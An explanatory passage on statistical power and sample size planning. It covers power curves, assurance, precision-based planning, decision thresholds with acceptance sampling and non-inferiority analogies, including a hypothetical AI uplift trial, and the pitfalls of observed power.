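Official guidance tells planners to vary their assumptions but mostly leaves the method to them. ICH E9 is a guideline on trial statistics that drug regulators in several regions share. The FDA's version says that a protocol "should" state the test, the hypotheses, both error rates and every quantity used in the sample size calculation, along with the basis for each estimate. It also says that it is "important to investigate the sensitivity of the sample size estimate" to departures from those assumptions, and that a range of sample sizes "may" help with this.

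E9 also lets a sponsor plan a trial around either the minimal effect that matters in treating patients or the anticipated effect, if that is larger. A company that expects a large benefit can therefore run a trial with low power to detect smaller benefits that patients would still value. E9 gives 10% to 20% as the conventional probability of a false negative. It accepts other values, but says it is in the sponsor's interest to keep the probability as low as feasible.

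DELTA2 is firmer on both points. It says researchers "should" carry out sensitivity analyses, varying inputs such as the target difference and the control group's success rate. In a definitive trial, at least one key group, such as patients or funders, should consider the target difference important. The target need not be the smallest important difference if a larger one is realistic, or if only a larger one would change practice. DELTA2 also reports an argument that the target should always be both important and realistic, and describes this as particularly apt for definitive trials. It does not call for a power curve.

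Lakens comes closest to asking for a power curve, though his advice doesn't bind funders or journals. When money or time has already fixed the sample size, he recommends reporting the effects that the study could detect with 80%, 90% and 95% power, or plotting power against effect size. In his example, 15 people per group give 90% power only for effects of at least d = 1.23. He adds that the curve means little until researchers compare it with the smallest effect of interest or the effects they expect, and that no cut-off defines an acceptable curve.

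E9's range of sample sizes and Lakens's curve present the same relationship in different ways. For 80% power, the course study needs 64 people per group if the gain is 7.5 points and the standard deviation is 15, but about 175 if the gain is 6 and the standard deviation is 20. The planner can see from that range that her budget may be too small. If she instead draws a curve for the sample size she can afford, she can see how much power the study would have at each effect size.

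The term "sensitivity analysis" can cause confusion here. EMA's *ICH E9 statistical principles for clinical trials* explains that a later addendum to E9 uses it for checks on whether the main analysis's conclusions are robust. A protocol can include many such checks and still base its sample size on one untested guess.

E9 also allows researchers to correct some of their assumptions partway through a long trial. Statisticians can check the overall variance or event rate without knowing which patients received which treatment, then recalculate the sample size. The trial team should plan for this in the protocol where possible and explain any consequences for the false-positive rate. In the course study, such a check could show that the standard deviation was 20 instead of 15, but not whether the researcher had guessed the effect correctly, because that requires comparing the groups.

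### Averaging power over uncertain effects

A planner who can say how likely different effects are can average the power curve over them to get the study's assurance. The course study has 40%, 81% and 98% power at d = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so if she thinks these effects are equally likely, its assurance is 73%. This is lower than the 81% power at her central guess because the curve flattens as the effect grows. An effect 0.2 smaller than expected lowers power by 41 percentage points, while an effect 0.2 larger raises it by only 17.

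Most planners would spread their belief over a continuous range. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The effect that the study eventually observes will differ from m for two reasons: the true effect may not be m, and chance will move the observed effect away from the true one. The variances of these two departures add, so before the study the observed effect has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation √(SE² + s²), where SE is the standard error. The probability that it exceeds the cut-off for significance is:

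Assurance ≈ Φ[(m − critical value × SE) / √(SE² + s²)]

For the course study, SE is 0.177 in units of d, so the cut-off is 1.96 × 0.177 = 0.346. If the researcher's belief is centred on d = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the numerator is 0.154 and the denominator is 0.267. Their ratio is 0.575, and Φ(0.575) is about 72%. The study has 81% power if the effect is exactly 0.5, but given her uncertainty, the researcher should expect only a 72% chance of a significant benefit. If her belief has a different shape, she can simulate the study as before but draw a new true effect from that belief for each run.

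Unlike power, assurance has a ceiling below 100%. As the sample grows, the formula approaches Φ(m/s), her probability that the course helps at all, which is over 99% in this example. If the standard deviation of her belief were 0.5, she would give the course a 16% chance of doing harm. Assurance could then not exceed 84%, so no sample size would bring it to 90%.

McShane and Böckenholt (2016), in *Planning Sample Sizes When Effect Sizes Are Uncertain*, define a power-calibrated effect size that can be used with ordinary software. Entering this single value into the usual formula gives the sample size at which power, averaged over the uncertainty in the effect size, equals the target. They argue that earlier methods either ignored the uncertainty, which made studies too small, or overstated it, which made them too large.

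In the course example, 80% average power requires about 92 people per group. The ordinary formula gives the same sample size for an effect of about d = 0.42, so 0.42 is the power-calibrated effect size. This value changes with the target power, dropping to 0.35 for 90% average power, which requires about 176 people per group.

The table compares four ways of planning the course study for a target of 80%, all using the same belief about the effect. The safeguard row uses the effect size that the researcher thinks the true effect has an 80% chance of exceeding.

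| Basis for planning | Effect entered (d) | People per group | Power if d = 0.2 | Power if d = 0.3 | Power if d = 0.5 | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | 0.50 | 64 | 20% | 40% | 81% | 72% |
| Power-calibrated effect | 0.42 | 92 | 27% | 53% | 92% | 80% |
| Safeguard effect | 0.33 | 143 | 39% | 72% | 99% | 88% |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.20 | 393 | 80% | 99% | over 99% | 96% |

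The power-calibrated design averages 80% power mostly because its power is high at large effects. It would still miss a 3-point gain nearly three times out of four, so it doesn't serve the school's interest in small gains. The average also depends on the researcher's belief about the effect size. If she centred that belief on an inflated published estimate and 0.3 would have been a more sensible centre, 92 people per group would give assurance of 52%.

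Assurance suits a funder who wants to know how likely a study is to succeed, allowing for the chance that the treatment doesn't work. Power at a small effect matters more to someone who must not miss an effect of that size.

### Precision instead of power

Some statisticians would drop power from planning and choose a sample size that makes the confidence interval narrow enough. Geoff Cumming, a psychologist who has long argued for estimation over significance tests, says in *Understanding The New Statistics* that he is ambivalent about power. He reasons that power is defined in terms of significance tests, so researchers who don't use those tests can ignore it and plan for precision instead.

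For two means, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, so a planner who wants it to extend by w needs 2 × (1.96σ/w)² people per group. If she wants to know the course's effect to within 3 points, that comes to about 193. The true effect doesn't appear in the formula. This is a real attraction after all the trouble with guessing effects, although she still has to guess the standard deviation. (Writers on precision also talk about "assurance", but they use it for the probability that the interval turns out no wider than planned.)

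The planner also has to justify the 3-point margin. Lakens knows of no literature that helps researchers choose a width, and suggests that fields may have to settle on a norm, as they did with the 5% alpha. If she sets the margin at the smallest effect of interest, the study will often miss an effect of that size. With 193 people per group, a true gain of 3 points is 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the interval will exclude zero only half the time. She needs 393 per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, which the precision formula doesn't show.

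Lakens reports that Richard Morey, a psychologist who works on statistical inference, defended power in 2020 by arguing that most people who plan for precision really want to distinguish the effect they observe from other possible effects. Lakens finds this convincing and gives the example of a researcher who expects a correlation of 0.4. She would consider a correlation below 0.2 too weak for her theory and one above 0.6 too strong for the mechanism she has in mind. If she wants an interval narrow enough to distinguish 0.4 from those values with high probability, she wants a test with adequate power.

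In the course study, suppose the school would definitely buy the course for a 6-point gain, would definitely not buy it for less than 3 points, and is undecided in between. An advocate of precision might ask for an interval no more than 3 points wide, so that it can never contain both 3 and 6. This takes about 769 people per group. The width doesn't determine which of the two values the interval will exclude, but a power calculation gives the probability of each outcome for a given true gain. If the true gain is 6 points, the interval will lie wholly above 3 in 97.5% of studies. If it is 5 points, the interval will lie wholly above 3 in 74% of studies and wholly below 6 in the other 26%. If it is 4.5 points, the two outcomes are equally likely.

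Morey's argument is persuasive when a decision depends on telling effects apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* cites his work to support the view that critics who call a study underpowered should say which effects it is underpowered to detect. A power curve lets them do this.

A researcher who needs an estimate for a cost model, and isn't making a claim about any particular value, can reasonably plan on the expected width of the confidence interval alone. A planner can also use the width to see which effects a disappointing result would rule out. Lakens calculates that with 15 people per group and an observed effect of zero, the interval runs from about d = −0.72 to 0.72. Effects larger than that are often obvious without a study. DELTA2 describes the expected width as helpful for planning, alongside the usual power calculation. The width and the power curve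 come from the same standard error, so a planner can report both without extra work.

### Choosing a sample size when the budget is fixed

Most planners can't choose whatever sample size the formula gives. Suppose the researcher has enough money to recruit 300 students and can return any she doesn't spend. She can use a family of power curves to decide how much of the budget to spend, if any.

1. **Convert money into people analysed.** If 10% of students will miss the exam, recruiting 300 leaves 135 per group. Recruiting 200 leaves 90.
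2. **Fix the effects that matter before drawing any curve.** She writes down 3 points as the smallest effect of interest and 12 points as the top of the plausible range. If she chose these afterwards, she would be tempted to pick values that suit the budget.
3. **Draw one curve for each affordable sample size under each plausible value of the other inputs.** Here that means a standard deviation of 15 or 20 points. With a success-or-failure outcome, it would mean several baseline rates.
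4. **Add curves for a better design.** Students' scores on an earlier exam can explain part of the variation in the final scores. If the two correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the variance, which is worth as much as nearly doubling the sample.
5. **Compare the curves at the smallest effect of interest, starting with the least favourable assumption.**

For a two-sided 5% test, the curves pass through these points:

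| Design | 3 points | 4.5 points | 6 points | 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per group, SD 15 | 27% | 52% | 77% | 92% |
| 90 per group, SD 20 | 17% | 33% | 52% | 71% |
| 135 per group, SD 15 | 38% | 69% | 91% | 98% |
| 135 per group, SD 20 | 23% | 46% | 69% | 87% |
| 135 per group, SD 15, adjusted for earlier exam | 63% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 135 per group, SD 20, adjusted for earlier exam | 41% | 74% | 93% | 99% |

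No design has enough power at 3 points under the least favourable assumption, so she can't just choose the cheapest one that does and return the rest of the money. The best choice is the full sample with the adjustment, which has at least 74% power for gains of 4.5 points or more, but between 41% and 63% at 3 points. Whether that is worth the money depends on how likely she thinks gains of 4.5 points or more are, and on how much the school would lose by missing a smaller one. If she goes ahead, she should state in the protocol that a 3-point gain will still be quite possible if the result is non-significant.

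If power were low across the whole plausible range, she should not run the study as a stand-alone test. She could recruit other schools, or collect the data for a later meta-analysis. Lakens considers the second option reasonable only if she shares the data where others can find it and there is a decent chance someone will do the meta-analysis.

If the school will decide this year whatever happens, however, even a small study improves on guessing, and the usual 5% alpha may be the wrong choice. For 50 people per group and an expected effect of d = 0.5, Lakens calculates 70% power at an alpha of 5%, which makes a false negative six times as likely as a false positive. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, he suggests raising alpha to 14.9%, which lowers the risk of a false negative to the same level. The two risks are equal only at d = 0.5, so she should redraw the curve at the new alpha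 and check the power at 3 points before the school agrees to the change.

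## Trials judged against a threshold fixed in advance

A decision threshold is an effect size, fixed before the data are collected, at which a decision changes. For example, a school might buy a course only if it adds at least 3 points. A threshold can also mark a harmful effect. Suppose a company will restrict an AI system if access to it makes novices at least twice as likely to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. (Some AI developers have set thresholds of this general kind.) The company plans a human uplift trial, which measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Fifty novices will use the system and 50 will work without it. The company expects 25% of the control group to succeed, so its threshold, a risk ratio of 2, corresponds to a 50% success rate in the treated group.

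### What power against no effect leaves out

With a one-sided 5% test, this trial has about 79% power to detect a doubling. That figure doesn't show that the trial suits the decision, because the test compares the risk ratio with 1 and the company needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 2. If the true ratio is 1.5, the system doesn't meet the company's condition for a restriction, yet 38% of trials will give a significant result. Recruiting more people makes this worse, and with 500 per group, over 99% of trials will be significant at the same true ratio.

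A non-significant result is a poor reason to release the system. If the true ratio is 2, the result will be non-significant in 21% of trials with 50 people per group and in nearly half of trials with 25 per group. A company that released systems on the basis of non-significant results would therefore be more likely to release a hazardous one if it ran a smaller trial.

### Three rules and their curves

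The company could compare the result with the threshold itself, using one of three rules:

- **Rule A:** the estimate is above the threshold.
- **Rule B:** the lower confidence bound is above the threshold, which is evidence that the true effect exceeds it.
- **Rule C:** the upper confidence bound is below the threshold, which rules out an effect that large.

If rules B and C each have a one-sided alpha of 5%, their bounds are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval.

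The general formula for power measures the true effect from zero. To get the curves for the three rules, measure it from the threshold instead. Let x = (true effect − threshold) / standard error. Then:

Probability of meeting rule A ≈ Φ(x)

Probability of meeting rule B ≈ Φ(x − critical value)

Probability of meeting rule C ≈ Φ(−x − critical value)

The critical value here is 1.645. If the true effect equals the threshold, x is zero, so a trial meets rule A half the time and each of rules B and C 5% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on how many people the company recruits.

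Estimated risk ratios are skewed, so the calculation uses their natural logarithms, which are closer to normal. The standard error of the log risk ratio is:

√[(1 − p₁)/(np₁) + (1 − p₂)/(np₂)]

If the system has no effect, both success rates are 25% and the standard error is 0.346. The threshold is ln 2, or 0.693, so the true effect is 2.00 standard errors below it. The estimate will be above the threshold in 2% of trials (Φ(−2.00)), and the upper bound will be below it in 64% of trials (Φ(2.00 − 1.645)). Repeating this calculation for other true ratios gives the three curves, shown here alongside the ordinary test against no effect.

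| True risk ratio | Significant against no effect | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Neither B nor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | under 0.1% | 64% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 17% | 0.5% | 24% | 75% |
| 2 | 79% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 96% | 80% | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 3 | over 99% | 94% | 47% | under 0.1% | 53% |

Rule A always gives an answer, but when the true ratio is near the threshold, that answer is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Rules B and C limit the risk of a wrong claim to 5%, but many trials meet neither. Suppose 12 of the 50 controls and 30 of the 50 treated people succeed. The estimated ratio is 2.5, with a 90% interval from about 1.6 to 3.9. The result is significantly different from no effect and meets rule A, but the company has neither shown that the true ratio exceeds 2 nor ruled it out.

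For true ratios between about 1.2 and 3, this is the most likely outcome, because rules B and C each have less than an even chance. With 107 people per group, that range narrows to about 1.4 to 2.7, and a system with no effect has a 90% chance of meeting rule C, compared with 64% in the planned trial. A lower baseline requires a much larger trial: if only 10% of the control group succeed, it takes about 321 people per group to have a 90% chance of clearing a system with no effect.

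### Acceptance sampling and the need for a gap

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on a similar decision in the 1920s. A buyer receives a batch, or lot, of parts, inspects a sample, and must either accept the lot or inspect all of it. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) set out to keep defective material away from the consumer at the lowest inspection expense. They started from the highest fraction of defective parts the buyer will tolerate in a lot. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot with exactly that fraction. The producer's risk is the probability that a lot of the factory's normal quality will fail.

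Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, work through the case of a lot of 1,000 parts. The buyer tolerates 3% defective with a consumer's risk of 10%, and the factory's normal output is 0.45% defective. Seven different plans meet the buyer's requirement:

- The smallest sample is 75 parts with no defects allowed, but 28.7% of normal lots then fail and need full inspection, which brings the average to 340 inspections per lot.
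- The largest sample is 325 parts with up to six defects allowed. Almost no normal lots fail, but every lot costs at least 325 inspections.
- The cheapest plan samples 170 parts and allows two defects. It has a producer's risk of 4.2% and an average of 205 inspections.

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the operating characteristic (OC) curve of such a plan as the probability of accepting a lot plotted against the lot's fraction of defective parts. Under the 170-part plan, the buyer accepts about 96% of lots at normal quality, three-quarters of lots that are 1% defective, a third of those that are 2% defective and 10% of those that are 3% defective. If the null hypothesis is that the lot is good, a failed lot is a significant result, so power at each fraction defective is one minus the OC curve's value. US regulations on inspecting food containers,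 which CustomsMobile reproduces, print an OC curve for every sampling plan they list, so a supplier can see in advance how often lots of a given quality will pass.

The curve for rule C is an OC curve for the company's trial. It gives the probability of clearing the system, which falls from 64% at a true ratio of 1 to 5% at a true ratio of 2. Dodge and Romig stressed that they used the number of defects only to choose an action, not to "estimate" a lot's quality. Rule C likewise determines only whether the company clears the system, whatever the company's best guess of the ratio.

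Acceptance sampling uses two quality levels, one that should nearly always pass and one that should nearly always fail. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, urges US defence testers to do the same. To pass a system that succeeds 90% of the time and fail one that succeeds 80% of the time, with at most a 10% chance of a wrong decision in each case, testers need 86 trials and can allow 12 failures. Truett complains that defence programmes often set only one required level. The probabilities of passing and failing a system at exactly that level add up to 100%, so the two risks can't both be small.

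His example is a requirement of 90% success, tested with 50 trials. If the testers allow up to two failures, a system that only just meets the requirement has an 11% chance of passing. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 54% chance, which falls to 28% if the testers allow just one failure.

A company that says only "we will clear the system if the ratio is below 2" makes the same omission. No affordable trial can distinguish a true ratio of 1.99 from 2, so the company also has to say which ratio it wants to clear reliably. For a 90% chance of clearance under rule C, it needs 107 people per group if the true ratio is 1 and about 483 if it is 1.5. For a 90% chance of confirming a hazard under rule B, it needs about 174 per group if the true ratio is 3.

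### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Drug regulators routinely use rules B and C. A non-inferiority comparison tests whether a new treatment is at most a fixed margin worse than an existing one. Sponsors often use it when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026, explains the test with confidence intervals. If higher scores are better and the margin is Δ, the whole 95% interval for the difference must lie above −Δ, which is rule B with a threshold of −Δ.

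When the outcome is an adverse reaction, the sponsor must show that the new treatment doesn't raise the risk by an unacceptable amount. This is rule C, the closest medical parallel to the company's problem. An equivalence comparison uses both rules, because the interval must lie above −Δ and below +Δ. The agency's 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. At that stricter level, the company would need 132 people per group instead of 107 to have a 90% chance of clearing a system with no effect.

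A badly run trial is especially dangerous under rule C. The agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity", and warns that without it two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a false claim of similarity more likely in a non-inferiority or equivalence test, but doesn't make a false claim of superiority more likely in a superiority test.

Suppose access to the system doubles the success rate, but a fifth of the treated group never use it. The ratio between the groups is then 1.8, and the probability of clearing the system under rule C rises from 5% to 10%. With 500 people per group, it rises to 31%, because the larger trial estimates this lower ratio more precisely. A company that relies on rule C should therefore check that treated participants used the system and knew how to use it.

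The company could also get a clearance too easily by raising its threshold. With 50 people per group, raising it from 2 to 3 would increase the chance of clearing a system with no effect from 64% to 94%, but the company would also have a 42% chance of clearing a system that doubles success. The draft guideline says that if a trial of feasible size can't exclude a difference that matters, the sponsor should admit that it can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard, rather than pick an arbitrary margin that the trial can meet. The agency also strongly discourages defining or changing a margin after the trial, since a sponsor will find it hard to prove that the data didn't influence the choice.

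A margin can be based on a judgement about what patients would accept, or on what earlier trials found. In the draft guideline's example, earlier trials put the existing drug's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 points, with 95% confidence. If the new drug is at most 4 points worse, it keeps at least 6 of the 10 points that the existing drug can be relied on to provide, or 60%. The guideline adds that preserving a fraction of the effect is not enough to justify a margin clinically, because losing even a modest share of a very large benefit may be unacceptable.

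*A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) argues against choosing among success criteria by their power, because criteria with different null hypotheses don't have comparable false-positive rates. Its example is a trial comparing a new HIV prevention drug with an injectable one that reduces infections by 92.8%. Preserving half of that effect on the log scale means reducing infections by 73.2%. A criterion that requires only a 30% reduction preserves 13.6% of the effect, and it is much easier to meet because it supports a much weaker claim. Similarly, at a true ratio of 3, the company's trial meets rule A 94% of the time and rule B 47% of the time, but only rule B limits the risk of a false claim to 5% when the true ratio is at the threshold.

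### The threshold inside an ordinary significance test

A researcher who tests only against zero still uses a threshold, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant. In the course study, with 64 people per group, it is d = 0.35. Lakens calls this threshold the critical effect size and recommends reporting it when the budget has fixed the sample size.

The sample size sets this threshold, so it may differ from the one that matters to the decision. With 393 people per group, an estimated gain of 2.1 points is significant. The school needs a gain of 3 points, so a significant estimate could still be too small to justify buying the course. In a two-sided 5% test, the critical effect size is 70% of the effect the trial has 80% power to detect, or 60% of the effect it has 90% power to detect.

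After a small trial, drug developers must decide whether a promising drug deserves a large one. *Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2018) describes a cancer trial that compares hazard ratios. The hazard ratio is the rate of disease progression or death in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. The trial needs 508 events to have 90% power to detect a 25% reduction in this rate (a hazard ratio of 0.75) with a one-sided 2.5% test. An observed reduction of 16% is then enough for statistical significance, even if the clinicians would consider it too small.

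Their dual-criterion design makes the second threshold explicit. The result must be statistically significant and the estimate must reach a decision value that clinicians choose in advance. If it meets both criteria, the drug goes forward; if it meets neither, development stops. Meeting only one is inconclusive, and the team then looks at other evidence, such as safety and secondary outcomes. The smallest suitable sample is the one in which an estimate equal to the decision value is just significant:

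Minimum n = σ² × z² / (null value − decision value)²

Here z is the critical value. For hazard ratios in a trial with equal groups, n is the number of events, the values are on the log scale and σ is about 2. A decision value of 0.80 with a one-sided 2.5% test gives 309 events. At a true hazard ratio of 0.75, the probability of success is then about 71%, compared with 90% in the standard design. The drop comes partly from having fewer events and partly from requiring a better estimate.

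Roychoudhury and colleagues used the design in a lung cancer trial. Disease typically progressed after about five months, and experts wanted to see an improvement of at least two months, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.70. With a one-sided alpha of 10%, the trial needed at least 52 events, but the planners chose 70 to give a more effective drug a better chance of success.

| True hazard ratio | Go forward | Stop | Inconclusive |
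|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 64% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 90% | 3% |

The bottom row gives the risk that a useless drug goes forward, which is 6.8% before rounding. The article's text gives this risk as 3.2%, but in its table 3.2% is the figure for an inconclusive result.

Some reviewers objected that a trial with 50% power at the decision value is underpowered. Roychoudhury and colleagues reply that this confuses the decision value with the effect used to plan a standard trial. They argue that if the true effect is exactly at the decision value, the estimate should be equally likely to fall on either side, and any other probability would bias the decision. This is a good answer when the two errors are about equally serious near the threshold. If they aren't, the decision maker should want a bias towards the less serious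 error.

The design also supports a weaker conclusion than rule B. It combines rule A with a test against no effect, so a drug can go forward even if the trial hasn't shown that its true effect reaches the decision value. Its developers had used it only in early trials, where a larger follow-up trial could correct a mistake. In *BOP2-DC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) developed a Bayesian version for the same stage of drug development.

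### Choosing the two error rates by their costs

A 5% alpha protects different people depending on the null hypothesis. Truett points out that inspectors in acceptance sampling presume a batch is good, so alpha is the producer's risk. Defence testers traditionally presume that a system falls short of the threshold, which makes alpha the consumer's risk.

The company has the same choice. If it presumes the system is safe and restricts it only when a trial meets rule B, it will fail 53% of the time to restrict a system that triples success. If it presumes the system is hazardous and restricts it unless the trial meets rule C, it will fail to restrict such a system less than 0.1% of the time, but it will restrict a system with no effect 36% of the time. The choice of default matters more than any ordinary adjustment of alpha. Rule C is the better starting point when a missed hazard is much worse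 than a false alarm.

Testers next choose the test's alpha. For a fixed sample size, lowering the consumer's risk (passing a bad system) raises the producer's risk (rejecting a good one), and vice versa. In Truett's example, testers with 50 trials want to pass a system that fails 10% of the time and reject one that fails 20% of the time. If they allow six failures, the consumer's risk is 10% and the producer's risk is 23%. If they allow seven, the risks are 19% and 12%. Truett says neither choice is right in general, because the decision depends on which error the testers would rather risk. A simple cost calculation can help them decide.

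Suppose the true ratio is either 1, in which case the company should release the system, or 2, in which case it should restrict it. Let G be the distance between those two effects in standard errors, which is 2.00 for 50 people per group. Let K be how much more weight a missed hazard deserves than a false alarm:

K = (cost of a missed hazard × probability that the ratio is 2) / (cost of a false alarm × probability that the ratio is 1)

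Raising the critical value slightly prevents some missed hazards and causes some false alarms. The expected cost is lowest where the two changes cancel, which for normal distributions happens at:

Critical value = G/2 + ln(K)/G

With 50 people per group and K = 10, the critical value is 1.00 + 2.30/2.00 = 2.15, so the company should use an alpha of about 1.6% for rule C. For other cases, the table lists the best alpha and then the probability of restricting a system that has no effect.

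| People per group | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16%, 16% | 1.6%, 56% | 0.05%, 90% |
| 107 | 7%, 7% | 1.2%, 25% | 0.1%, 54% |
| 200 | 2%, 2% | 0.5%, 8% | 0.1%, 20% |

If K is 100, the planned trial is hardly worth running, since the company would restrict a harmless system nine times out of ten. It would do better to pay for a larger trial or to restrict the system without one. (At such small alphas the normal approximation is rough, so a company in this position should check the figures by simulation.)

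The best alpha also changes with the size of the trial, so a fixed convention such as 5% can't be right for every study. Hald (1978) makes a similar criticism of acceptance sampling in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*. He calls the popular practice of specifying two quality levels and two risks "not an acceptable solution" unless the risks depend on lot size and the other parameters. Wrongly accepting a lot of 10,000 parts lets through far more defects than wrongly accepting a lot of 100.

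K is the weak point of the calculation. A missed hazard may be ten times as bad as a false alarm, but if the company believes there is only a 10% chance that the ratio is 2, K falls to about 1.1 and the best alpha rises to 15%. A company that wants to release its product has a reason to believe the hazard is unlikely, so outsiders should ask for both figures separately and see how alpha changes when they substitute their own. Disagreements about K matter less in larger trials. A tenfold difference in K moves the critical value by 1.15 with 50 people per group and by 0.58 with 200.

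The company can plan to take a second sample if the first is inconclusive. Under Dodge and Romig's double sampling plans, inspectors accept a lot if the first sample is good enough, inspect the whole lot if the sample is bad, and otherwise draw a second sample. Dodge and Romig found that this generally saved more than 10% of the inspection work, and sometimes as much as half. As in other sequential designs, each stage needs a stricter cut-off than a single-sample test would. In one of their plans, a lot at the tolerance limit has about a 6% chance of passing on the first sample and a 4% chance of passing on the second, for a total consumer's risk of 10%. The company would likewise have to divide its alpha between the stages and write both cut-offs into the protocol.

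## Reading and reporting a finished study

A study's power curve doesn't depend on its results, so a reader can still use it after the study ends to judge whether the study had a good chance of detecting the effects that mattered. For the same reason, the curve can't show which true effects are likely. The reader needs the estimate and its confidence interval for that.

### Which effects could the study have missed?

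Critics often dismiss a study with a non-significant result as "underpowered". The course study, with 64 students per group, had a 20% chance of detecting a 3-point gain and a 99% chance of detecting a 12-point gain. The criticism is therefore fair if they care about the smaller gain but wrong if they care about the larger one. A critic can make any study look underpowered by choosing an effect close enough to zero. Schachtman Law's *Improper Claims That Studies Lack Power, Made Without Specifying An Alternative Hypothesis* (2013), a post on a law blog, argues that a claim of low power is meaningless unless it includes both the alternative hypothesis and the significance level.

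Someone defending a study can do the reverse. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) describes litigation over whether the epilepsy drug gabapentin raises the risk of suicidality, in which Greenland was a statistical expert for the plaintiffs. The defence's expert calculated that trials with 4,932 people had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18, and concluded that the trials would have consistently detected a risk about three times as high.

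Greenland objected that the expert had worked backwards from 80% power to get 3.18, although the plaintiffs had never claimed an effect that large. He also objected that the expert had taken his baseline rate of 0.22% from trials of all anti-epileptic drugs, when only one of the 2,029 placebo patients in the gabapentin trials had an event, a rate of 0.05%. The trials' power to detect a relative risk of 2, which courts often use as a guideline, was under 25% at the expert's baseline and under 10% at the lower one. The approximate 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.15 to 8.8, so the trials provided almost no information about the side effect.

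A reader should therefore ask which effects a study was likely to miss, and which baseline rate the researchers used to work that out.

### Observed power restates the p-value

Some statistical packages report "observed power", which is the power a study would have if the true effect equaled the observed one. Researchers have used it to explain non-significant results. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) lists 19 applied journals that had published articles recommending power calculations after the data were collected, and at least two journals had policies asking for them.

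Observed power adds nothing to the p-value, because both depend only on how many standard errors the estimate lies from zero. If that number is z, then for a two-sided 5% test:

Observed power ≈ Φ(|z| − 1.96)

For the course study, this gives:

| Observed gain | p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 points | 0.001 | 91% |
| 6.8 points | 0.01 | 73% |
| 5.2 points | 0.05 | 50% |
| 4.4 points | 0.10 | 38% |
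| 3.4 points | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1.8 points | 0.50 | 10% |

When p is exactly 0.05, the observed gain lies on the cut-off for significance, so observed power is 50%. Every non-significant result in a test like this has observed power of about 50% or less, which makes almost any study with a null result look underpowered. (Hoenig and Heisey point out that tests with skewed statistics can be exceptions.)

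Observed power also misleads when researchers compare null results. An observed gain of 4.4 points is stronger evidence that the course works than a gain of 1.8 points. But the larger gain also has higher observed power, 38% compared with 10%, so someone who thinks that high power makes a null result more convincing would treat it as the stronger evidence of no effect. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

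*The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (Replication Index, 2026) disputes the blanket warnings against calculating power after the data are in. It objects that researchers often treat power calculated in advance as unconditionally desirable and post-hoc power as suspect. The complaint has some merit, because a planner who takes her effect size from a single small pilot is relying on an equally noisy estimate. That is a reason to distrust her calculation too, but it doesn't make observed power any more informative about the study that produced it.

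### A non-significant result with high power

Power is a fair way to judge a study's design when it is calculated at an effect size chosen independently of the study's result. A gain of 3 points matters because of the school's costs, and earlier evidence might suggest a gain of 7.5 points. Neither figure depends on the gain the researcher observed, so power at those effects is not a restatement of the p-value.

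Problems arise when a researcher uses power to interpret a null result. She might argue that because her study had 81% power to detect a 7.5-point gain and found nothing significant, the true gain is probably close to zero. Cohen endorsed a version of this reasoning in his 1988 handbook. According to Hoenig and Heisey, he held that if a study has high power to detect an effect of a given size and the result is not significant, the researcher can conclude that the true effect is smaller than that size, with a risk of error equal to beta.

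Hoenig and Heisey object that beta was fixed before the study, so the argument leaves out the size of the observed effect and the precision of the estimate. Suppose two studies of a course, each with 64 students per group, both find a gain of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 15 in the first and 20 in the second. The first has a p-value of 0.06 and 81% power to detect a gain of 7.5 points, while the second has a p-value of 0.16 and 56% power. The first study is stronger evidence that the course works, yet under the argument it would count as stronger evidence that the course does nothing, because its power is higher.

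Greenland gives a hypothetical drug-safety example in which a non-significant result favours a doubling of risk over no effect, despite high power to detect that doubling. In a series of flawless trials, 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo; 48 patients on the drug and 32 on the placebo have an adverse event. The result is not significant (p = 0.07), and the power to detect a relative risk of 2 is over 85%. The estimated relative risk is 1.5, which is proportionally closer to 2 than to 1. The p-value for the hypothesis that the true relative risk is 2 is 0.20, about three times the p-value for no effect. The data are also about 2.3 times as probable if the relative risk is 2 as if it is 1.

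This can happen because the cut-off for significance is often more than halfway from no effect to the effect that the researcher had high power to detect. In Greenland's example, a relative risk of 2 is about 3.1 standard errors from no effect (on the log scale), so the halfway point is at 1.55. The estimate is at 1.81, past the halfway point but short of the 1.96 needed for significance.

The same gap exists in the course study. Its minimum detectable effect is 7.4 points, so an observed gain between 3.7 and 5.2 points is not significant but is closer to 7.4 than to zero. If the true gain is 7.4 points, about three-fifths of non-significant estimates will fall in this range.

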